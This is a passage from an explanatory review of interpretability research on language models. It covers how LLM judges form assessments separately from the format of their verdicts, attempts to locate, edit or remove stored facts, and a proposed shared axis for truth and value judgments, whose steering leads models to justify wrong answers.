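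The researchers acknowledge another possibility, that the Latent Evaluator's activity in these cases is itself specific to the format, which would leave no common assessment to transfer. The circuit could also be incomplete. That is plausible for Gemma-3-12B on reviews and helpfulness, where the circuit recovered almost none of the gap between ratings, but less so for entailment, where 25 connections recovered 96%.

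The successes are also open to interpretation. The inserted activations come from a run on a better text, so they may carry information about that text along with any assessment of it. The later layers could be judging that better text. When Feldhus and colleagues reversed the transfer, inserting activations from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt, few ratings rose to 4 or 5, and Qwen2.5-7B's average grammar rating fell from 2.29 to 1.65.

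They also tried steering the model by averaging the difference in the evaluator's activations between good and bad sentences in grammar prompts, then adding double this average while the model rated entailment. Qwen2.5-7B's mean expected rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In the same kind of test on Gemma-3-12B, random vectors of equal length lowered the rating, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its length.

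But when they took the direction from yes-or-no prompts about similarity and added it to rating prompts about similarity, Qwen2.5-7B's rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08, and no model's rose by more than half a point. Adding a judgment independent of format should have clearly raised the ratings. Feldhus and colleagues take the result as a sign that the formatters are separate. It fits at least as well with a direction that partly represents "a high number comes next", which would help in every rating task and in no yes-or-no task.

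### Removing the effect of the instruction

Stronger evidence that judgment and expression differ comes from experiments that keep the content fixed and vary the instruction. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from mathematics, science and trivia datasets, then asked them whether each answer was correct. Depending on the prompt, the models had to reply with "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", or a letter. In some prompts, the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, and in others they reversed the usual meanings, so that "No" meant correct.

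The first test used a simple probe. Its direction, w, is the average final-layer vector for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, with each vector taken just before the verdict. A new case's score is the dot product of its vector with w. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and anything lower means the ranking is reversed. The probe's AUROC was 0.815 on the ordinary question but only 0.650 on the negated one.

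An invented example shows why. Suppose the model's vector has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the model judges the answer right and −1 if it judges it wrong, and the second is +1 if the model is about to say "Yes" and −1 if it is about to say "No". Under the ordinary question, right answers give (1, 1) and wrong ones (−1, −1), so the probe learns w = (1, 1). Under the negated question, right answers give (1, −1) and wrong ones (−1, 1). Both score zero, so the probe can't tell them apart, although the first coordinate still does. Removing the second coordinate from w lets the probe separate right from wrong answers under both questions.

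In a real model the coordinates come without labels, so Jang and colleagues had to find the ones that carry expression. For each input i they subtracted the vector under one instruction from the vector under another:

h_i(a) − h_i(b)

The model is judging the same content in both runs, so the difference mainly reflects the instruction. They centred these differences and used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The leading directions, typically eight, form the columns of a matrix E and span what they call the expression subspace. They then removed the part of the probe that lies inside it:

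w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and EEᵀw is the part of w inside the subspace. That part accounted for about half of the probe's squared length. The next table compares AUROC before and after removal, then gives the figures for a probe trained directly on the new instruction and for the model's own verdict.

| Instruction | Original probe | After removal | Trained on this instruction | Verdict |
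|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Negated entailment question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.627 |
| Negated safety question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 | 0.782 |

Removing the subspace restored nearly everything that a probe trained for the new instruction could find, while removing a random subspace of the same size did not. The researchers did not use the instructions in the table to find the matching subspace, but they did use negated questions from other tasks. When they left those out, the AUROC on the negated correctness question reached only 0.733. The method therefore generalises from negation in one task to negation in another, but works less well when no negated questions are used to find the subspace.

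These probes were trained on whether answers were actually correct, so they could be detecting the truth rather than the model's opinion. To address this, Jang and colleagues trained another probe on the model's own answers to the ordinary question ("Is it correct?") and applied it to vectors from the negated question ("Is it incorrect?"). Among cases where the model contradicted itself, for example by answering "Yes" to both, the probe still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. In these cases the model seems to keep the assessment behind its ordinary verdict but fail to convert it correctly into an answer to the negated question. Such contradictions can be common, with Qwen2.5-7B giving inconsistent verdicts on about 71% of MMLU exam questions.

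Jang and colleagues claim only to have found a separation in the hidden state, not separate mechanisms. Their results also don't separate knowledge from judgment. A probe on the last token of the answer reached 0.741 before the model was asked for a judgment, compared with 0.812 afterward, so much of the signal may come from what the model knows about the subject. The model's confidence while writing the answer can't fully explain this signal, because probes also worked on candidate answers taken from the datasets. But a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones could reflect stored facts as much as evaluation.

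### When the verdict forms

Results from different depths of the network also suggest that the model makes its assessment before expressing it. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, the original probe did almost equally well halfway through the network whether the question was ordinary (0.786), negated (0.783) or reversed so that "No" meant correct (0.781). The directions that interfere with the probe take effect late, so at 90% of the depth it scored 0.813 on the ordinary question but 0.632 on the negated one and 0.648 on the reversed one.

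Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, found a similar order in Themis and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to grade text. They planted errors, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense, in news summaries and copied activations from runs on the intact summary into runs on the damaged one. MLPs in the first six layers registered the change at the altered word. In Themis, attention heads in layers 13 to 15 then carried the information to the last position, and later MLPs built up the rating.

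They also used the logit lens, which converts vectors from earlier layers into token scores the same way the model converts its final vectors. Ratings became readable at about layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was built from, already had the same routing, with ratings appearing at layer 28. Training a model to grade therefore seems to adjust existing circuits, so it is reasonable to look for judge circuits in general-purpose models. But Vasava and Jiang studied only ratings, so their results don't show whether other formats use the same circuits.

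The information that decides a verdict can be present well before a logit lens can read it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) gave models two answers to compare, then replaced the vector at the final position with one from a run with the answers in the opposite order. In the median judge, this first flipped the verdict reliably at 58% of the network's depth, while the lens could not read the verdict until 91%. Replacing the vector flipped the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could read it in 34 of 39 judges. The depths are approximate because they tested only ten layers per model, on 8 to 12 pairs of items.

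The same experiments show why researchers should check estimated contributions by intervention. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a common shortcut, ranking components by how much each adds directly to the final scores, and compared this ranking with the effect of switching the components off. The correlation was only 0.31, largely because 82% of the effect passed through other components. PEAP's gradients follow these indirect routes, so the low correlation doesn't apply directly to PEAP.

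However, expression also involves early layers of the network. Feldhus and colleagues' own list of formatters for grammar in Gemma-3-12B includes heads in layer 6 of 48. The format instruction is in the prompt from the start, and some parts of the model respond to it long before the model reaches a verdict.

### Information missing from the verdict

An automatic judge can be wrong even though its activations contain enough information to be right. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

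Most of that figure could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's score fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The gap between the activations and the verdict is therefore real, but much smaller than the headline numbers suggest.

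It is less clear that the gap contains the judge's own assessment, because probes trained on human labels can learn to combine information in ways that the judge never does. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a preference can be read from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the preference in reaching its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two and leave the third open. The probes also transferred poorly. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on an eighth beat the judges' verdicts in only one of eight cases, and a probe that read a general sense of quality should have done better.

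The advantage also depends on the task. Across eight benchmarks, it was largest where length alone predicted the human label well (a rank correlation of 0.90). On two benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time, reading the activations gave no advantage. Feldhus and colleagues used the same format and got similar results. They compared several signals with human ratings, including a single direction inside the Latent Evaluator. The ordinary expected rating matched human ratings better than the internal direction did in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and better than the model's single most likely rating did in 14. For ratings, then, the output probabilities already contain much of the information that the verdict leaves out, and an engineer can recover it without reading the activations.

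Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations that carries the judges' preference for longer answers. Removing it eliminated the bias but did not change how often the judges agreed with people. Agreement should have risen if the bias had been overriding a better assessment that the judges had already formed.

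## Can facts be removed while judgment stays?

To show a double dissociation, researchers need one model that loses judgment but keeps its facts, and another that loses facts but judges as well as before. Researchers have tried to locate facts inside language models since about 2020. Most wanted to understand, correct or delete those facts, and few checked what happened to judgment.

### The search for stored facts

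The search began in the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared an MLP to a memory made of key-value pairs:

MLP(h) = f(hKᵀ)V

Each row of K is a key, which responds to a pattern in the incoming vector h, and f is a nonlinear function. The matching row of V is a value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the key's response. A key and its value form one MLP neuron. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments about television shows. But a typical text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was a word that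 none of its neurons ranked first. An MLP can therefore work as a memory without keeping each fact in its own neuron.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up its effect on the probability of the right answer. This picked out about four neurons per fact, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for a similar number of neurons chosen for being highly active. A 29% fall would only take a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, so the model would often still give the right answer.

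*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applied a different method, causal tracing, to GPT models. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, which lowers the probability of the right answer, then restores the original activations in one place and measures how much of that probability returns. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Tracing suggested that facts were stored in MLPs in the middle layers. The 2022 paper also introduced ROME, which overwrites a fact by changing one MLP's weights. ROME worked best in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

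Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. One reason may be that ROME succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% in every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this also means that ROME can overwrite a fact in layers where tracing finds no sign of it. A successful edit may override a fact without removing it, so it is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*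 (2024) goes further and argues that such edits change brittle patterns in the tokens a model produces without changing its knowledge.

### Removing one fact from every format

Later work also undermined the assumption that a model stores each fact once. Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that each serve one fact in one format. They considered whether a single store with a separate readout for each format could explain this. If so, ablating the readout for true-or-false questions should damage every fact in that format, and ablating the store should damage a fact in every format, but neither happened. Even when the search could reuse components, the neurons it found for the same fact in two formats overlapped by only about 5%, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

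Removing "Canberra" from a model's completions may therefore leave its ability to reject Sydney intact. Written reasoning can also recover a fact that the model no longer gives in direct answers. In Gemma-2-9B, Elhelo and colleagues ablated the components that supplied facts about the locations of landmarks. Accuracy fell by 20–72%, depending on the format, when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. When they ablated the components for a different format, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for reasoned ones. The model seems to use its other encodings of a fact when it reasons. A test of whether a fact has been removed should therefore include completions, verification and written reasoning.

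It may be easier to cut off a fact earlier, where the model identifies what the text is about. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. One neuron in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B responded to Barack Obama's name, including most misspellings of it. Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons tested this way, one for each person or place, 131 had a similarly selective effect, though the evidence was weaker in other model families. The intervention is harsher than an ordinary ablation because a negative multiplier reverses the neuron's effect.

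If recall and verification both depend on recognising the name, disabling a neuron involved in recognising it should impair both, even if the model stores the fact separately for each. Yona and colleagues measured recall, so their results don't show whether the model would also accept false claims about Obama or could still rate the style of an essay about him.

### Removing what few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came closest to removing facts in bulk in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They divided a model's weights according to how widely the training text depends on them, then removed the narrowly used part, without targeting particular facts.

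The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Training has brought it close to a minimum, so a small step of size ε in a direction d, which changes many weights at once, affects it by roughly this much:

L(θ + εd) ≈ L(θ) + ½ε² dᵀHd

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and H, the Hessian, contains the loss's second derivatives. The curvature in direction d is dᵀHd. If it is high, even a small change to the weights in that direction makes predictions much worse. If it is close to zero, the direction is flat and a small change has little effect.

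For a single passage that a model has memorised, some directions have very high curvature, because a slight change in the weights ruins the recitation. But these directions have low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose 1,000 texts all depend on one direction with a curvature of 2, and one of them, which the model has memorised, also depends on another direction with a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 2 in the shared direction and only 0.1 in the other. Low average curvature therefore marks directions that few texts depend on.

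The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and, for each weight matrix W they studied, recorded the vectors a that entered it and the gradients g of the loss at its output. They then averaged these into two matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

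The eigenvectors of A, written v_j, are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue μ_j measures how strongly typical inputs use that direction. The eigenvectors of G, written u_i, are directions in the output, and each eigenvalue λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to them. W is a sum of components, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

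The estimated curvature of a component is λ_i × μ_j, so it is high when typical inputs use the component heavily and the loss depends on its output. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and did not edit the attention heads.

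| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Open-book facts | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, can be given as a closed-book test, where the model has to recall the answer, or as an open-book test, where the prompt contains a source. The edit lowered the closed-book score from 78.0% to 64.8%, but the open-book score only from 76.0% to 72.0%. Both tests use the same questions, so damage to the model's ability to understand questions or phrase answers can't easily explain the difference, which suggests that the edit mainly impaired access to stored facts.

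The edit harmed arithmetic even more, so it does not remove only facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on university-level computer science questions did not fall.

The edit also damaged some facts more than others. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The edit therefore separates mechanisms that are widely used from those with narrower uses. Rare facts depend mostly on the narrower mechanisms, but common facts apparently don't, and a rare kind of judgment might. Bullinaria warned about this confound between frequency and type of task in experiments on verbs.

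Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general harm. Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with two other ways of removing memorised text but report no random control, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to facts and arithmetic would follow from any edit of this size to these layers. The results on the two forms of TriviaQA differ, so the damage is unlikely to be purely general, though recall might still be the more fragile ability.

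### Did the edited model still judge well?

None of the spared tasks involves rating quality, similarity or helpfulness. The nearest equivalents are parts of BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, that require the model to choose between two verdicts. The table puts chance at 50% for these tasks and at zero for the fact tests.

| Task | What the model decides | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy lost |
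|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | Whether a person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 82.4% | 82.8% | none |
| Sports understanding | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 84.0% | 83.2% | 2% |
| Snarks | Which of two sentences is sarcastic | 76.4% | 74.7% | 6% |
| Hyperbaton | Which of two sentences orders its adjectives correctly | 77.2% | 72.8% | 16% |
| Causal judgement | Whether people would say one event caused another | 60.4% | 56.7% | 36% |
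| TriviaQA, closed-book | The missing fact | 78.0% | 64.8% | 17% |
| PopQA | The missing fact | 80.7% | 59.8% | 26% |

Sports understanding is the most informative task because the model has to know which sport an athlete plays and then judge whether a sentence about the athlete makes sense. Performance on it barely fell after the edit. But most of the athletes are famous, and the edit tends to spare common facts, so the model may have kept the facts it needed as well as the ability to judge.

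Hyperbaton is the task closest to the grammar ratings that Feldhus and colleagues used, and it lost about as much of its above-chance accuracy as closed-book TriviaQA did. The drop is only 11 questions out of 250, and the drop in causal judgement is seven out of 187, so both could be partly due to chance. Accuracy on formal fallacies, where the model decides whether an argument is valid, started at 54%, too close to chance for a drop to be informative. On BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers yes or no, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.4%. The edited model kept most of its ability to reach a verdict when the prompt contained the information it needed, but the evidence on grammatical acceptability is mixed.

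Balanced Subnet, one of the comparison methods, seems at first to show the opposite dissociation. It switches off selected MLP weights to make a model forget chosen memorised passages. It reduced the model's PopQA score only from 80.7% to 77.9%, but reduced sports understanding from 84.0% to 66.4% and hyperbaton from 77.2% to 58.8%. Each edited model is therefore better than the other on one kind of task, which is the crossover Shallice recommended looking for.

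However, some of the low scores may come from broken output. The model edited with Balanced Subnet often produces nonsense, such as repeating the word "measure", when given text it has memorised, and it may have memorised BigBench-Hard's example prompts, which are fixed and public. Its score for sorting words fell from 13.6% to 0.4%. The edit also did not spare facts consistently. On a third test of facts, Relations, the paper reports a score of 0.268 for this model and 74.9 for the original, which is a steep fall whether 0.268 is a percentage or a fraction.

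The curvature experiment supplies part of one half of a double dissociation by showing that a model can lose much of its recall but keep most of its reasoning and several kinds of two-way verdict. The other half, a loss of judgment with the facts intact, would have to come from the same model. But Feldhus and colleagues removed judging components from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 and did not test it on ratings. A direct test would make each change to a separate copy of the same model, then run both copies on the same fact and rating tasks. Ratings of grammar and sentiment would be the most informative because they depend least on rare facts.

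### Ablation, unlearning and dropped layers

Other researchers have separated recall from reasoning more directly, though reasoning is also only related to judgment, not identical to it. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a double dissociation with a random control in Qwen2.5-7B.

| What they disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
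|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

The double-dissociation index that Saha and colleagues use would be 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 points is four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions also required little reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Most models could answer that from memory. The paper's claim that early layers handle recall and late layers handle reasoning is also poorly supported, because only three layers consistently favoured reasoning and two of them were layers 1 and 2. The pattern is what one would expect if recall and reasoning were partly separate, but the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

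A cruder approach is to delete whole layers. Song, Wang and colleagues (*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, 2025) removed layers from Llama and Qwen models and concluded that knowledge and retrieval depend on the early layers, while reasoning depends more on the middle and late ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy at looking up a value by its key by as much as 80 points, while removing later layers had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, removing certain middle or late layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 50 points.

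Much of this contrast may come from how the researchers scored the answers. Their knowledge and retrieval tests compared the probabilities of the options, while their mathematics test required the model to write out a solution. When they scored MMLU exam questions by comparing probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate its answers to the same kind of question, removing middle and late layers also did serious damage. A long answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of a fatal error, only 37% of solutions will avoid one. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern. Removing a single layer sometimes sharply lowered scores for written mathematics and code, while scores on classification benchmarks were relatively robust.

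Answer length matters when testing judgment because a rating usually takes one token. If a researcher removed a late layer, ratings would probably look as robust as multiple-choice answers, and written critiques would probably look as fragile as mathematical solutions. Neither result would be strong evidence of where in the model evaluation happens. Researchers have to test facts and judgments with answers of similar length before they can compare the damage to each.

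Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing chosen material, is the most practical way to remove facts, but its results are discouraging. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which moves facts into an external memory, reports that unlearning methods that change the weights reduce a model's general usefulness, and attributes this to entangled knowledge. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) argues that reasoning and facts overlap in the same MLP weights. But a drop in general usefulness doesn't show whether the model lost judgment, fluency or neighbouring facts. The drop could also come from a poor training method, since Merullo and colleagues removed much of a model's recall with little loss of logic.

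### Why languages separate and school subjects don't

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) propose that training data explains why some abilities are easy to separate and others aren't. They looked for neurons devoted to one kind of text in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 MLP neurons. They compared four groups of academic subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

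For each neuron they measured M, its average activation on each kind of text, ignoring the sign, and calculated the share that belonged to each:

share of neuron n for domain d = M(n, d) / sum of M(n, ·) over all four domains

A neuron with average activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1 across the four domains has a share of 60% for the first, and a neuron with no preference has 25% for each. The researchers set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons, which respond strongly to everything. They switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for one domain and tested the model on all four. They then subtracted the effect of switching off an equal number of random neurons to get a damage matrix, with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each test. If each domain has its own neurons, the large numbers lie on the diagonal.

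They did for languages and code. The damage here is measured in nats, a logarithmic unit. An increase of 1 nat means the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

| Model | Neurons with a share above 60% | Damage to the same domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
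| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B. Switching off the neurons for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by a factor of more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by 0.013 nats.

For academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60%, and 99% of them were below 39%. Yet a probe could tell from the activations which group of subjects a question came from with more than 85% accuracy. The information was easy to detect, but it was not confined to a set of neurons that the researchers could remove.

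Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrices for subjects flat, which is a little too strong. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12–18 points on that subject and by 3–8 points on the others, beyond the effect of the random set. That is a weak preference, and part of it comes from the elementary science neurons, whose loss harmed every subject. Differences in measurement also explain part of the contrast with languages. The researchers tested languages by the probability of every token in a passage, which registers small changes and has no upper limit, but tested subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They also used only one random set for each comparison. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between languages and subjects, because it is so large.

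### Does the training data explain it?

They argue that removable parts form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese, Spanish and code use largely different tokens from English, so training on each one repeatedly adjusts its own set of neurons and leaves the others unchanged. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them adjusts the same neurons. If they are right, facts and judgments should be hard to separate, because they occur in the same sentences. For example, a hotel review may say in ordinary English both that the lift was broken and that the stay was miserable.

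The first half of the claim is well supported. Three models from different developers show the same pattern, and the mechanism is plausible. But the researchers did not vary the training data, so the evidence is a correlation across eight kinds of text. Languages also differ from school subjects in other ways, such as requiring the model to produce different output tokens for Chinese and English. The neurons for Chinese and Spanish were concentrated in the final layers, where the model prepares its output.

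The case they present as a closer test does not help much. When they switched off the Chinese neurons, GSM8K accuracy changed by −10.0 points in Llama-3.2-3B, −1.3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and +0.7 in Mistral-7B, again relative to the random set. They attribute the differences to how much Chinese mathematics each model saw in training, but they assume these amounts rather than measure them. Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company, so it probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Llama and, by their explanation, should show the larger effect. With 150 problems and one random set per model, some of the variation may be noise.

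Cleanly separating one kind of text does not isolate a separate ability. Switching off the code neurons lowered GSM8K accuracy by 16 to 24 points, although the problems are in English. Digits and symbols may link mathematics to code, which would fit the explanation. Alternatively, both may depend on the same step-by-step calculation, which would not fit it. Similarly, neurons found by comparing reviews with encyclopedia articles might encode the style of reviews, and removing them might damage something other than judgment.

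The "only where" half of the claim looks wrong as a general statement. The two forms of TriviaQA ask the same questions in the same language, yet the curvature edit damaged performance on one much more than on the other. Elhelo and colleagues found separate components for the same fact in formats that share most of their words. Both groups used methods that could find separations that ranking neurons by average activation would miss. A neuron that is equally active on two kinds of text can still do different things for each, and, as Saha and colleagues showed in small networks, two abilities can occupy different directions across the same neurons. So the absence of subject neurons does not show that subjects are inseparable, and a similar absence of neurons specific to facts or judgments would not show that those are inseparable either.

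A proper test would change the training data and keep the architecture fixed. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does this, though for a different purpose. Before training, it replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders, so the model never learns to associate facts with those names. It makes the same replacement when the model is in use, then restores the real names in the answers. Comparing such a model's ratings with those of a model trained on the original text would show how much judgment can develop without facts about named things. The comparison would leave open whether facts can be removed from a model that learned facts and judgment together.

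## Do judgments of truth and of value share one mechanism?

A model accepts a claim as true when it answers "Yes" to whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it makes a value judgment when it supports a policy or calls a headline good news. If the same mechanism does both, removing the model's ability to judge value would also remove its ability to affirm facts it has learned.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models place judgments of truth and of value on one scale.

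### A single axis for "good" and "true"

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of value on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version of the task, the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it rated its support from 0 to 9. For each layer, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt and computed the first principal component, the direction in which these vectors vary most. This is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

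average of ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

where h_i is the vector for statement i and h̄ is the average over all statements. They used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. Apart from that, the calculation made no use of the model's answers.

At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's score along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. The main direction unsurprisingly tracks the answer, because the prompts differed only in the statement and the model was about to pick one of two letters. The same direction also affected other tasks, which is more informative.

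Lu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its vectors at layer 28. Steering towards "support" made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It also made the model favour the positive word in pairs such as "healthy" and "unhealthy", but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple".

To test factual judgment, they asked whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong, and took the first principal component of the resulting activations as a truth axis. When they scored the same activations along the truth axis and the value axis, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.995. A similar test with sums such as "1 + 2 = 4" gave a correlation of 0.988. They named the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence is how good something is and assent is the model's acceptance of a claim.

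### How close are the two axes?

The figure of 0.995 compares scores along the axes, not their directions, so it doesn't show that the axes are almost identical. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and the first varies ten times as much as the second. If one axis is (1, 0) and the other is (0.64, 0.77), they are about 50 degrees apart, but scores along them have a correlation of 0.99 because the first coordinate dominates both.

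The supplementary results also report a correlation of 0.640 between the value axis and the truth axis in Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a correlation near zero, so the two axes do overlap. But only about 41% (0.640²) of the truth axis's squared length lies along the value axis.

The researchers repeated the analysis in eight models, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. The last two columns give the AUROC for predicting the model's own answers and the correct answers in the letter-order task.

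| Model | Truth and value: scores | Truth and value: axes | Word valence and value: axes | Predicting the model's answers | Predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.684 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.595 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
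| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 0.327 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.706 |

Truth and value overlap in every model, but the size of the overlap varies and is modest in Llama-3.1-8B. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answers better than it predicted the truth. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the letter-order questions right, yet the axis predicted its answers perfectly. The axis therefore encodes something better described as "assent" than as "truth".

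Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis reflects a model's internal confidence, but confidence may not be a single quantity either. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction behind a model's stated confidence is nearly at right angles to the direction that best predicts whether its answer is correct.

### Arguing for a false answer

The most striking experiments had models write out their reasoning before answering. One task asked about the alphabetical order of 30 pairs of words. Another used 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The researchers measured whether steering pushed towards the correct answer or away from it:

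alignment pressure = α × D

Here α is the strength of the push, from −1 to 1, and D is 1 if the correct answer is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. A negative α therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

As the pressure became more negative, the models gave more wrong answers and wrote justifications for them. Asked "Are toads frogs?", Qwen2.5-14B wrote about the differences between toads and frogs when pushed towards "No", and wrote that toads belong to the same group of animals when pushed towards "Yes". Lu and colleagues call reasoning a "coherent hallucination" when it contains false claims but fits the answer. On the TruthfulQA questions, moving the pressure one unit away from the truth multiplied the odds of coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19. The odds of contradictory reasoning, where the facts are correct but the answer contradicts them,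 rose by a factor of about 15.

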